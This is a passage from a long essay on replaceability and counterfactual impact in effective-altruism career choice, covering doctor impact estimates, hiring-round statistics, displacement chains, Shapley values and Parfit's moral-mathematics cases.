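A more serious problem, which Todd acknowledged, is that the market for doctors may not work like the model. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan distinguished applying to medical school from staying in medicine once qualified. A school leaver who applies competes for a fixed number of places and so adds almost no doctors. Qualified doctors have already passed that barrier, and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thought a figure of about 0.5 was plausible for those who stay. He supposed that years of training make most doctors reluctant to leave, and that hospitals can only partly replace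 them with nurses.

Later versions gave much lower figures. Fulcra's *Many people who want to help others become doctors*, a repost of an earlier career guide from the charity, gives 140 extra years of healthy life per doctor. In 2023, Lewis began a new estimate in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)*, with a smaller allowance for relief from disability. His corrections in *Part 2* lowered the estimate to one or two lives.

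| Version | Average doctor | One extra doctor | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2,600 QALYs (90 lives) | 760 QALYs (25 lives) | 600 QALYs (20 lives) |
| 2023 | 2,100 DALYs (70 lives) | 200 DALYs, or 100 after controlling for wealth and other factors | About 40 DALYs (one or two lives) |

Lewis briefly considered a simpler method in 2012. The NHS was willing to pay around £25,000 for a QALY, so a doctor's career salary should buy about 120 of them. He set this method aside because it assumes that the NHS moves money freely between salaries and treatments, but its estimate was much closer to his later figures than those from the three methods he preferred.

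In its current guide, 80,000 Hours puts a doctor's impact at 100 years of healthy life, or about three lives. It says this figure accounts for the work of nurses and other staff, and for the fact that another applicant would have taken the place at medical school. But 100 was Lewis's 2023 figure before he corrected for either, and each correction at least halved it. 80,000 Hours also says that the number of medical students "won't change". If so, a new student contributes only the difference in skill between them and whoever would have had the place, and Lewis's halving for replacement may still leave the figure too high.

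A doctor should achieve far more where there are few other doctors. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)*, Lewis estimates that one more doctor averts 2.5 DALYs a year in the UK, 14 in India, 62 in Kenya and 141 in Burundi, which has 10 doctors per 100,000 people. He calls the estimates for the other three countries even more uncertain than the UK one, and suspects that poor countries may need community health workers more than doctors.

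These estimates also measure the effect of adding a doctor to a country, and a volunteer may not add one. Médecins Sans Frontières, which sends doctors to such places, is selective, doesn't always recruit in every specialty and always wants donations. Lewis takes this as a sign that a lack of willing doctors may not be its main constraint. If it could easily send someone else to Burundi, few of the 141 DALYs a year would depend on which doctor went.

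## How much better the first choice is than the second

MacAskill assumed that when a charity job attracts many applicants, the runner-up will be nearly as good as the first choice. Many employers disagree and say that losing their first choice would be a serious blow.

In August 2019, Robert Wiblin tried to explain this disagreement in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?*. He used a spreadsheet to simulate random pools of applicants and recorded how far the best applicant in each pool was ahead of the second best. He found that either side could be right, depending on how widely ability varies among applicants.

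### Two ways that ability might vary

Wiblin compared two distributions. One was the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most people are close to the average and the number of people falls equally on both sides. The standard deviation measures the curve's width. About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average, one in 44 is more than two above it, and one in 741 is more than three above it. A normal distribution tends to appear when many small influences add together, as they do for height.

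In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. To produce one, give each person a score z from a bell curve and calculate:

output = e^(σ × z)

Here e is about 2.718 and σ (sigma) sets the spread. Each extra standard deviation multiplies a person's output by the same amount. If σ is 1, people one, two and three standard deviations above the median produce 2.7, 7.4 and 20 times the median output. If σ is 0.4, they produce 1.5, 2.2 and 3.3 times the median. Output tends to follow this distribution when the factors behind it multiply. For example, a researcher who has twice as many good ideas as a colleague and finishes twice the share of them will publish four times as much.

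Downey's *It's Levels* gives the example of Brian Scalabrine, who played professional basketball but was never a star. After he retired, he played talented amateurs one-on-one and beat them by a combined score of 44 to 6. He said he was much closer to LeBron James than they were to him.

### What happens as more people apply

Wiblin found that when ability is normally distributed, the gap between the top two applicants shrinks as the pool grows and levels out at about 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the first choice is a modest setback. When ability is log-normally distributed, the gap widens as more people apply. When he lowered σ to 0.4, however, the gap stayed about the same size however many people applied.

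The average gap can also be worked out without a simulation. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral for the average score of the best applicant, the second best, or any other. There is also a shortcut. Suppose you remove one applicant at random from a pool of n. There is a 1 in n chance that you removed the best one, and only then does the top score fall, to the runner-up's. Adding the nth applicant therefore raises the average top score by one nth of the gap, which means:

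gap = n × (average top score among n − average top score among n − 1)

Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the average top score for pools of up to 200 applicants. It is 2.5076 standard deviations above the mean for 100 applicants and 2.5040 for 99, so the average gap between the best and second-best of 100 is 100 × 0.0036, or 0.36 standard deviations. The table shows this gap for three pool sizes and converts the scores into log-normal output, with σ = 1 and a median of 100.

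| Applicants | Gap in a normal distribution (standard deviations) | Log-normal output of the best | Log-normal output of the runner-up | Log-normal gap | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 466 | 272 | 194 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 1,228 | 857 | 371 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 2,557 | 1,918 | 639 | 25% |

The log-normal figures are geometric means, so they describe a typical hiring round. Arithmetic means over many rounds would be higher, because a few rounds would include a superstar.

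These figures agree with Wiblin's finding. The gap in output more than triples between 10 applicants and 1,000, because near the top of a log-normal distribution a small difference in score means a large difference in output. But the runner-up does relatively better in a larger pool, typically producing 58% as much as the best among 10 applicants and 75% as much among 1,000. The ratio of the best applicant's output to the runner-up's is e^(σ × the gap in scores), and the gap in scores shrinks as the pool grows, so the ratio falls whatever σ is.

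Wiblin concluded that the top candidate becomes less replaceable as more people apply. This is true if replaceability means the amount of work an employer loses when that candidate says no, but false if it means the share of the candidate's work that would have happened anyway, which rises from 58% to 75%. The top candidate in a larger pool therefore has more counterfactual impact but a lower counterfactual share. Someone choosing between two jobs needs to compare their counterfactual impact. The counterfactual share is useful for deciding how much to discount an estimate of a job's direct impact.

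Wiblin left out power laws for simplicity, and they give a third answer. In the simplest, the Pareto distribution, the fraction of people who produce more than x is proportional to 1/x^α. If α is 2, a quarter of the people who pass any given level, such as the runner-up's output, also pass double that level. The best applicant therefore has a one in four chance of producing more than twice as much as the runner-up, whether the pool has 10 people or 10,000. The runner-up typically produces 61% as much as the best applicant, so the counterfactual share stays at 39% as the pool grows, while the gap in output keeps growing.

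A particular person does not necessarily do more good by facing more competition. The best of 1,000 applicants is usually much better than the best of 10. Suppose output is log-normally distributed and the best applicant in a pool is three standard deviations above the middle, with an output of about 2,000. Their lead over the runner-up would typically be about 1,600 in a pool of 10, 900 in a pool of 100 and 300 in a pool of 1,000. They are also less likely to come first in a large pool.

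### Who applies, and for how many posts

Wiblin was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. He had seen some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine. He suspected that output varies much more in academic research but noted that measures such as citation counts probably exaggerate the differences.

He also assumed that applicants are a random sample of one population. People who would be terrible at a job rarely apply for it, and the most talented people may be looking for something more senior. If these effects are large, applicants will vary much less than the population does. With σ at 0.4, the best of 100 applicants typically has a counterfactual share of only 13%. But 80,000 Hours had often found that its best candidates needed strong encouragement to apply, because they were busy or underrated themselves, so an employer that looks harder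 for applicants may find better ones.

Ball, who had been looking for work in effective altruism, wrote in the forum thread *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (2025) that she had applied for about 25 jobs since January. Most had attracted 300 to 400 applicants, and one had more than 1,200. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that five of its hiring rounds had drawn between 91 and 137 applicants. Another commenter thought that at least 800 of the 1,200 had no chance, because people use automated tools to apply for everything. The number of serious candidates is probably closer to 100 than to 1,000 in most rounds, and may be much lower.

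One organisation told Wiblin that it had many similar candidates and struggled to choose between them, but it was hiring ten people from one large pool. He calculated that, if ability is log-normally distributed, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the top two.

The ten people hired still aren't equally replaceable. If any of them declines, the employer will hire the eleventh-ranked applicant. In a pool of 100 with σ at 1, the eleventh typically produces about 350, so the tenth adds about 20 and the best adds about 880. The best person therefore has a larger counterfactual share than if the employer were hiring only one. But an applicant who gets one of ten offers usually doesn't know where they ranked.

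### What employers say

In 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people from organisations that support the effective altruism movement. It asked them to imagine a typical hiring round and say how much money they would need to receive to be indifferent between hiring their first and second choices, and how much to be indifferent about leaving the post empty. The results appear in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025).

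| | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second, median | $50,000 | $225,000 |
| First choice instead of second, mean | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice instead of an empty post, mean | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Counterfactual share implied by the means | 33% | 31% |

The share is the value of having the first choice instead of the second, divided by the value of having the first choice instead of nobody. It is about a third at both levels, but lower for the typical respondent. The median ratio between the two values was 5 for junior posts and 4 for senior ones, giving shares of 20% and 25%.

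Respondents also valued their second choices highly, but the median value of a junior second choice was $95,000, which Moss and Sleegers point out may be close to the full cost of employing someone. An organisation may then prefer to leave the post empty, in which case all of the first choice's work is additional.

These figures are rough. The answers ranged over two or three orders of magnitude. People had 30 minutes for a long survey, and several said they felt rushed or found the questions very hard. The attendees may not represent employers in general, because the organisers chose them partly for their knowledge of branding and funding. Earlier surveys produced much larger sums, but they asked about losing an existing employee for three years.

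The Centre for Effective Altruism's main recruiter, who had worked on its hiring for more than six years, couldn't remember a case where the top two candidates were indistinguishable. The recruiter said the gap very often seemed large, and gave the example of a current guess that the top candidate might have twice the impact of the second. Sometimes the gap was so large that the organisation hired nobody and important work didn't happen.

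A recruiter for operations roles at Rethink Priorities, by contrast, usually ended up choosing fairly arbitrarily between several good candidates for non-senior posts. Another person, who had filled about 20 operations roles, guessed that about 15 had an alternative candidate worth hiring.

A gap of two to one is large in Wiblin's model. With 100 applicants and σ at 1, the first choice would be at least twice as good as the second in only about one hiring round in seven. For a gap that large to be typical, σ would have to be about 1.9, which means an applicant one standard deviation above the median would do nearly seven times as much as the median applicant. With only 10 serious candidates, σ would have to be about 1.3. That is possible for a role where one person sets the direction of a project, but it seems unlikely for most jobs. Employers may instead be overestimating the gap.

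### Whether hiring can identify the best candidate

In the *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* thread, one commenter gave several reasons to think that survey respondents overstate how much better their first choice is than their second. Respondents probably knew how their first choice had turned out, whereas the second choice was more of an abstraction. The commenter also pointed out that, taken literally, the survey's averages mean an organisation would be indifferent between its first choice working about two thirds of full time and its second choice working full time, at the same cost. The commenter thought this might be true of some jobs, but wouldn't assume it of most.

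The commenter mainly doubted that an employer can tell who the best candidate is. Even the SAT, the American college admissions test, can't do this reliably. Its designers have had decades to refine it, but on a section scored from 200 to 800, the standard error of the difference between two scores is still about 40 to 45 points. A hiring process has fewer questions and more subjective marking. If an employer would pick three or four different people in five runs of the same hiring round, the winner of any one run is unlikely to be far ahead of the runner-up, or even of the fifth candidate.

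Psychologists have for decades compared people's scores at selection with their later performance at work, usually measured by supervisors' ratings. They report a correlation, where 0 means the scores predict nothing and 1 means they predict perfectly. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, summarise the meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and find that earlier summaries had overstated most of the correlations because researchers had applied a statistical correction to many studies that didn't need it.

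Structured interviews, in which the employer plans the questions in advance, had the highest average correlation, at 0.42. Job knowledge tests scored 0.40, work samples 0.33 and unstructured interviews 0.19. For general ability tests, a newer meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century found 0.23. Results varied a lot between settings. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of correlations ran from 0.18 to 0.66, which Sackett and colleagues attribute partly to how well employers design the interviews. Combining six methods raised the correlation to 0.61.

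Because these correlations are well below 1, the expected gap in performance between the first and second choices is much smaller than the gap in their scores. If one applicant scores 0.36 standard deviations higher than another and scores correlate 0.42 with performance, we should expect the first to perform only 0.42 × 0.36, or 0.15, standard deviations better. The table applies this calculation to a pool of 100 applicants. Its last column assumes that the correlation is with the logarithm of output and that σ is 1.

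| How the employer chooses | Correlation with performance | Expected real gap (standard deviations) | Chance that the first choice is better than the second | Counterfactual share if ability is log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 1 | 0.36 | 100% | 30% |
| Six methods combined | 0.61 | 0.22 | 58% | 20% |
| Structured interviews | 0.42 | 0.15 | 55% | 14% |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.19 | 0.07 | 52% | 7% |

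Even with all six methods, the employer's first choice has only slightly more than a 50% chance of being better than the second. An employer that takes structured interview scores at face value will think the gap is more than twice its real size. That could explain why many recruiters see large gaps. The error is hard for them to discover because they never find out how the person they rejected would have done the job.

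Wiblin expected measurement error to shrink the gaps in his model, and they did shrink when he later multiplied each applicant's true productivity by a random factor that typically ranged from 0.4 to 2.2. But the error he added was probably too small. If 95% of the factors fell in that range and σ was 1, the employer's assessments would correlate at about 0.9 with the logarithm of output, far above anything in the selection research.

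The table may understate how well employers can choose. Other researchers have argued that the correction Sackett and colleagues dropped can matter in some of the studies, so the true correlations may be higher. But even with the older estimate of 0.54 for work samples, the first choice has only a 56% chance of being better than the second. Employers may do better with methods that these figures don't cover, such as the trials of several days that 80,000 Hours always ran before hiring people. The correlations are also averages across many kinds of job, most of them unlike research or running a charity.

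Measurement error matters less when the gap is very large. If one applicant has already done similar work brilliantly and no other applicant has done any, the employer doesn't need a precise test to choose between them. Such a gap is more likely for senior posts, which would fit the survey's finding that respondents put a much higher price on losing their first choice for a senior post than for a junior one. But the implied share was about the same at both levels, so the survey is not evidence that senior people are harder to replace in proportion to what they do.

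Someone with a job offer can ask the employer how close the decision was, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's recruiter encouraged people to do this. If the employer says nobody else was good enough, the person isn't replaceable in that round, at least in the employer's view. If the employer says the person was clearly ahead of a strong runner-up, the real gap is probably smaller than it seemed. Employers seem to think well of many runners-up. According to High Impact Professionals' 2025 memo *More sharing of top candidates*, more than 40 organisations had recommended over 200 people to other employers, often after turning them down in the final round.

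## What the displaced candidate does instead

When a rejected finalist goes on to do good work elsewhere, the person who got the job has helped to bring that work about. MacAskill left this effect out of his calculation for Sophie, comparing her only with the person who would otherwise have had her post.

### Following the displacement chain

In his 2012 thesis, Todd calls that comparison the Simple Analysis. He objects to it because of what he calls the Iteration Effect. If you take the post, your would-be replacement goes to work somewhere else and displaces a third person, who displaces a fourth. The Sophisticated Analysis adds up the gain or loss at every step of this displacement chain.

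*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of a software developer who joins Charity A. The runner-up, who is nearly as good, goes to Charity B, which would otherwise have hired somebody less skilled. That person goes to Charity C and replaces somebody who wasn't fully qualified. If the four would do 100, 90, 75 and 40 units of good in any of the three posts, and the fourth then leaves charity work, the charities gain 10, 15 and 35 units, or 60 in total. The Simple Analysis counts only the first 10.

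Todd also defended the Dominance Thesis, which holds that the consequences of a career choice that come through the job itself usually settle which option is ethically better. To the objections that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and that taking a harmful job may send a bad signal to others, he replied that the job's consequences are often large enough to outweigh both. By 2015 he gave the moral objections more weight. The thesis is useful only to people who can estimate the chain of displaced candidates, which he later said was very hard.

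### What accepting an offer adds

One formula can hold most of the assumptions behind the replaceability argument. Suppose you have a job offer, and let:

- V1 be the good you would do in the post
- V2 be the good the runner-up would do in it
- p be the chance that the runner-up would fill it if you declined
- F be the good the runner-up would do elsewhere
- A be the good you would do elsewhere

If you accept, the world gets V1 from you and F from the runner-up. If you decline, it gets A from you, and from the runner-up it gets V2 with probability p and F with probability 1 − p. Subtracting the second total from the first gives:

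what accepting adds = V1 − A − p(V2 − F)

The table takes V1 as 100, V2 as 70 and p as 0.8. The last column supposes that you have another option worth 60.

| Runner-up's value elsewhere (F) | Value before subtracting your other option | Value after subtracting A = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | −16 |
| 40 | 76 | 16 |
| 70 | 100 | 40 |
| 90 | 116 | 56 |

When F is zero, the formula reduces to the familiar replaceability argument, and you should turn the job down. If F is more than 20, you should accept it.

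When F is 70, your counterfactual share is 100%, so you are irreplaceable even though there is a four in five chance that somebody else would fill the post. The runner-up does 70 units of good wherever they work. If you decline and they take your place, this post gains their 70 units, another employer loses them, and nothing makes up for the loss of your 100. Most of the work in this post would have been done anyway, but only because work of equal value elsewhere would not have been.

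If the runner-up would do more good elsewhere than in the post, your impact is more than 100% of the good you do in the post, because you have also kept them out of a job where they would do less good.

The formula also shows when vacancies and gaps between candidates matter. If F is zero, the answer depends heavily on p and V2, but if F equals V2, neither has any effect. Someone who is confident that the runner-up will do equally good work elsewhere therefore doesn't need to know how close the hiring decision was.

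F is easy to overestimate because it is the runner-up's counterfactual impact elsewhere, not their direct impact. Suppose the runner-up moves to a post where they do 60 units of good, but a third candidate would certainly have done 50 there and will now do nothing useful. The runner-up's move adds only 10, so F is 10 and your own figure is 52. Counting all 60 would give 92.

The whole chain can fit into the same formula if every step looks alike. Suppose that at each step there is an 80% chance that a runner-up would fill the post, doing 70% as much good, and that a displaced person's next job offers k times as much scope for doing good as the one they missed. The counterfactual share c is then the same all the way down, so:

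c = 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × (1 − kc), which gives c = 0.44 ÷ (1 − 0.56k)

If displaced people do nothing useful, k is 0 and the share is 44%. The share rises to 61% if each next job offers half as much scope, 89% if it offers nine tenths, and 100% if there is always another post just as good.

### Whether the runner-up finds other good work

Todd thinks F is often high when the other applicants are altruists. In the podcast by Koehler and colleagues, he argued more generally that if taking a job merely displaced somebody who then achieved nothing, nobody could ever add anything, which is "clearly not how the world works". One more capable person who wants to work on a problem should mean more work gets done on it.

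He argued that a displaced person could at least earn to give, but conceded that if this does much less good than the job they missed, whoever took that job is more replaceable. Earning to give may do very little good. Someone who donates 10% of $60,000 a year would need almost 16 years to give the $95,000 at which the typical respondent in the 2024 survey valued a junior second choice.

People who had watched applicants fail to find work were less optimistic. One commenter on the EA Forum imagined two candidates for a post, one of whom would generate $500,000 of value a year and the other $400,000. Hiring the stronger candidate adds $100,000 a year if the weaker one then does nothing useful, but close to $500,000 if the weaker one finds something almost as good. People in effective altruism usually assumed something near the higher figure, the commenter said. The commenter had come to doubt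 this, and put the chance at more than 50% that the rejected candidate would either be unemployed for a significant period or keep an ordinary job and donate a much smaller sum.

If that chance is half, and the rejected candidate otherwise finds work worth the full $400,000, F is about $200,000 and the stronger candidate adds about $300,000. That is three times the Simple Analysis estimate, so even pessimism about runners-up's other prospects doesn't justify returning fully to that estimate.

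Others in the discussion agreed. Someone who had been hiring for Rethink Priorities said that it had turned away many strong applicants whom it would gladly have hired with more money or more managers. They also described candidates who narrowly miss one job after another, and pointed out that a long search uses up candidates' time and may discourage them so much that they give up. These accounts all came from people close to hiring, one of whom hoped to check them against survey data on unemployment in the movement. The commenter who gave the 50% figure relied partly on private information about who was failing to get junior jobs.

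The two views may describe different jobs. Where good applicants consistently outnumber posts, the chain ends with someone who is left without one, and a newcomer adds only the difference between themselves and that person. Where skills are scarce, the chain can end with someone filling a vacancy. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of a machine learning expert willing to work for a government or a small charity. Even if several people apply for that job, one of those turned down may take another that would have stayed empty, and all the good done there then counts toward the newcomer's impact.

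In reply to a reader's comment, the essay's author took a narrower view, writing that a research assistant has no counterfactual impact if somebody else would have done the job equally well, unless the assistant frees up other people's time in a way their replacement wouldn't. By the formula, this is right only if F is zero. If V1 and V2 are both 70, F is 40 and the runner-up is certain to fill the post if you decline, taking the job still adds 40 before subtracting the value of your other option.

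The same reasoning applies to employers, who can sometimes do more good by not hiring the best candidate. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* points out that GiveWell and MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit) hire many people who would do a lot of good anywhere, so their work for the organisation matters only to the extent that it does more good than what they would do elsewhere. Suppose the best candidate would do 100 units of good in a post and 60 elsewhere, while the runner-up would do 70 in the post and nothing elsewhere. Hiring the best candidate produces 100 units in total, while hiring the runner-up produces 130 (70 in the post plus 60 from the best candidate elsewhere).

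Few employers could confidently take into account what candidates would do if not hired, since they know far less about that than about how the candidates interviewed, though they can at least ask candidates about their other plans.

### When the runner-up has different priorities

So far F has measured good on a scale that everyone shares. But a person who cares mostly about AI safety may displace someone who then works on farm animal welfare, and may value that work much less than the displaced candidate does.

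One forum post argues that this gets worse along the chain. The runner-up for a job at an AI safety organisation probably cares about AI safety. The person the runner-up displaces is less likely to, and by the fourth or fifth step the people involved may be no more committed to the cause than the average member of the movement. The post suggests that if 10% of the movement puts your cause first, you might multiply the value of a late step by as little as 0.1.

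In the earlier case, the runner-up would do 70 units of good anywhere. If you think their other work is worth a tenth of what they think it is, F falls to 7, and taking the job adds about 50 units instead of 100. If you think it is worth half, taking the job adds 72.

This gives people with unusual priorities a reason to prefer work whose value doesn't depend on what displaced people do, such as donating or taking a post that would otherwise stay empty. It also gives them a reason against taking jobs that serve several causes at once, such as building up the effective altruism movement, because applicants for those jobs have mixed priorities. These jobs are a kind of public good because every cause benefits from them, so if everyone reasoned this way, too few people would want to do them.

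Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people should apply to the organisations they care about least, in order to push other applicants towards better causes. The post's author rejects this because it is unlikely to be the most effective thing a person could do and because the applicant would have to mislead the employer.

The discount also assumes that you are right about which cause matters most. Someone who thinks the runner-up has good reasons for their own priorities should apply a much smaller discount.

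### Comparing yourself with the last person to get in

Since nobody can trace a whole chain, another forum post suggests a shortcut based on Wins Above Replacement, a baseball statistic that estimates how many more games a team wins with a given player than with the substitute it would otherwise call up. A person choosing a career would compare themselves with the least able person who still gets into the field, and ignore everyone in between.

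This works exactly when every post offers the same scope for doing good. In the example of the three charities, the gains were 100 − 90, 90 − 75 and 75 − 40. The 90 and the 75 each appear once as a gain and once as a loss, so they cancel, leaving 100 − 40 = 60.

It fails when the best people hold the most important posts. Suppose the four developers have skills of 10, 9, 7.5 and 4, and the good done in a post is the developer's skill multiplied by 10 at Charity A, by 5 at Charity B and by 1 at Charity C. The first developer's presence then adds 10 at Charity A, 7.5 at Charity B and 3.5 at Charity C, or 21 in all. Comparing the first developer with the last at Charity A gives 60, which is far too high, and comparing the first with the runner-up gives 10, which is too low.

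The post tests the proposal by simulating 10,000 choices between two fields. In one test, the larger field had 1,000 candidates for 100 jobs, the smaller had 100 candidates for 10 jobs, and candidates were equally able in both. A calculation that followed the whole chain favoured the larger field 49% of the time, comparison with the last person to get in favoured it 53% of the time, and comparison with the runner-up favoured it only 26% of the time. People's abilities are further apart in a small field, so the runner-up tends to look far behind.

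These percentages show that comparing yourself with the runner-up is biased towards small fields. They don't show how often this shortcut picked the same field as the full calculation in individual cases, which is what a person choosing between two careers needs to know. The model also assumed that anyone without a job in the field achieves nothing, which presupposes that the pessimists are right about F.

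The author put the chance that using the shortcut would noticeably increase people's impact at only 15%. The last person to get in is also hard to identify. For someone studying wild animal welfare, the relevant group might be other wild animal researchers, everyone who works on animal welfare, or everyone who wants to do good with their career.

### Whether one person's difference is the right measure

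All these calculations estimate what changes when one person chooses differently, so when several people are needed for the same result, they can attribute the whole result to each person.

In *Shapley values* (Sempere 2019), Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. Together they could fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good. Each could then correctly say that the 15 units would not have happened without their money, so their counterfactual impacts would add up to 30. If each instead funded a separate $1,000 project that produces 10 units, the real total would be 20.

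Sempere argues that donors who maximise their counterfactual impact will choose the joint project, because 15 is more than 10, but this holds only if each expects the other to choose it. If Alice expects Bob to fund something else, her $1,000 achieves nothing in the joint project, and she will do more good by funding a project of her own. Counterfactual reasoning can therefore keep two donors in the worse arrangement, although it isn't enough by itself to lead them into it.

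Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total impact. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and each would have done so without the other, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero. Every replaceable worker is in a similar position.

Sempere's alternative is the Shapley value, Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing up the result of joint work. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, explain it with two farmers who need to move a lump of hardened magma that neither can lift alone. The first to arrive adds nothing, and the second adds the whole lift. But it would be odd to call the second a better worker, so the Shapley value averages over both orders of arrival and gives each farmer half the credit.

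In general, you list every order in which the people involved could have joined, work out what a given person adds at the moment they join, and take the average:

Shapley value = (sum, over all orders, of what the person adds on joining) ÷ (number of orders)

Alice adds 0 to the joint project if she joins before Bob and 15 if she joins after him, so her Shapley value is 7.5. That is less than the 10 for an individual project, so she and Bob would both choose their own projects. Newton and Leibniz would each get half the credit for calculus under Shapley values.

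Sempere's main argument is that no other rule has the same set of attractive properties. The shares always add up to the total. People who contribute equally get equal shares, and people who would never add anything get nothing. The order in which people join doesn't matter, so nobody can raise their share by holding back until others have committed.

Sempere then applies Shapley values to hiring. Seven qualified people, who would otherwise be idle, apply for a post in which any of them would do 100 units of good. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is 0 and the organisation's is 100. Sempere gives Shapley values of 85.71 for the organisation and 2.38 for each applicant, but these are the figures for six applicants, not seven. The organisation adds 100 unless it is the first to join, which has a one in eight chance with seven applicants. Its Shapley value is therefore 87.5, and each applicant's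 is 12.5 ÷ 7, or about 1.8. Either way, most of the credit goes to the organisation for creating the post.

Shapley values seem more encouraging than the replaceability argument, since everyone who could have done the job gets some credit. But they can be a poor guide to what to do, as a reader of Sempere's essay showed using the essay's hiring example. Suppose each of the seven candidates has time either to apply or to do 2 units of good by donating. With six applicants, each has a Shapley value of 2.38, which is more than 2, so people would keep applying until there were six. One would get the job, five would waste their time, and the seventh would donate, for a total of 102. If they reasoned counterfactually, they would see that a second applicant adds nothing, so one would apply and six would donate, for a total of 112.

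### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosopher Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, had already attacked a simpler version of this idea, which he called the share-of-the-total view. On that view, each person who helps produce a benefit has produced an equal share of it. Carter, in *Dilemmas*, quotes two of Parfit's cases against it.

A hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift. You can join three others there, or go elsewhere and save ten people on your own. If you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place, so 110 people will live instead of 100. The share-of-the-total view still favors joining, because your share of the hundred lives would be 25.

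Here the fifth person is the runner-up, and the formula for job offers gives the right answer. V1 and V2 are both 100, p is 1, F is 0 and A is 10, so joining adds 100 − 10 − 100 = −10.

In the other case, nobody can take your place on the platform, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the hundred is still 25, so on the share-of-the-total view you should leave. If you do, the hundred die. With p at 0, the formula gives staying a net gain of 100 − 50 = 50 lives.

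A simple use of Shapley values leads to the same mistakes. When there are five possible rescuers, each has a Shapley value of 20 lives, more than the 10 you could save elsewhere. When there are only four, each has a value of 25, less than the 50 you could save elsewhere.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that this leaves out part of the problem, because calculating the values properly requires first working out the best that each possible group could achieve, including everybody acting together. With five possible rescuers, the best plan is for the other four to stand on the platform while you save the ten. But once you know the best plan, you know what to do, and the Shapley value only divides the credit.

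Some advocates go further than Sempere. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value where people cooperate. The strongest reply is that using the Shapley value can lead to the worse choice when other people have already committed their resources. If Bob has irrevocably given his $1,000 to the joint project, Alice can complete it and produce 15 units, or walk away and produce 10. If she went by her Shapley value of 7.5 for the joint project, she would walk away.

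She can avoid this by treating Bob's donation as fixed. She is then the only person still deciding, and the Shapley value of someone who decides alone is their counterfactual impact, which here is the full 15. The two methods therefore give different results only when other people's choices are still open.

How often this is true is a matter of judgement. Many large donors adjust their budgets when they see what others give, even if those budgets seem fixed, so a funder who treats them as fixed may make the same mistake every year.

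Shapley values also require much more information, because they depend on what every possible group of participants would achieve. The number of groups doubles with each extra participant, so eight people form 256 groups, counting the empty one, and 20 form more than a million. Côté and Steuwer think Shapley values would in principle give accurate estimates for projects whose benefits arrive all at once, such as changing an oppressive social norm, but that using them takes far more knowledge than anybody has in aid work.

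The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a participant. In one of Sempere's examples, an Indian state spends $60 million on vaccinations, and an NGO that sends out reminders raises the number of people vaccinated by 500,000. If the government is one participant, the NGO's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government is ten agencies, all of them necessary, the NGO's value falls to about 45,000, although everyone has done the same things. Either way, the NGO's cost per vaccination is lower than the government's. But a job applicant who wanted to know their share would have to decide, without any fact about the job to settle it, whether the charity, its funders and each of its staff were separate participants.

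Several people can each be responsible for a whole result. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate that you win by two votes to one. Any one of you and the two judges who voted for you could have changed the outcome alone. This is a problem only if somebody adds the three contributions together.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends the same view with an example about voting. If a vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election whose result is worth $10 billion, it is worth $1,000 on average. A voter who counted only a $1,000 share of the benefit would value the same vote at a hundredth of a cent, and might well not vote. The essay accepts that effective altruist organisations can judge themselves by their undivided impact, but warns against careless claims about what the whole movement has achieved.

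### Acts that matter only together

Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act makes no difference by itself.

Sempere uses the example of GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI was withholding in 2019. Suppose that many people could rebuild the model and release it, and that the first release does all the damage, 10 million units. If ten people do this, each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so each person's counterfactual harm is zero. The Shapley value assigns each of them a million units of harm. On Parfit's view, each acts wrongly as one of a group that together does great harm, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require dividing up the damage.

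Philosophers have disputed whether Parfit can hold both positions. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) summarises two criticisms. Jackson argues that people who judge acts by their consequences make no mistake in looking only at the effects of each act. Eggleston thinks Parfit is right to look at sets of acts, but that this commits him to saying that merely taking part can matter morally, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view.

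The miners example suggests a way to reduce the conflict. If the sets we compare include the one in which four other people stand on the platform while you save the ten elsewhere, that set is better than any in which you join them. Thinking about sets then gives you no reason to take part where you aren't needed.

Somebody with a job offer can treat other people's behaviour as given and use the formula, because the employer has already created the post and the runner-up's reaction is roughly predictable. An organisation that influences many people at once can't take their behaviour as given. Suppose 80,000 Hours persuades ten people to apply for a post that would otherwise stay empty, and any of them could do the job. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero, because one of the other nine would have filled the post. The charity's counterfactual impact is a filled post, less whatever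 good the ten would have done with the time they spent applying.

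## Whether effective altruism lacked people or money

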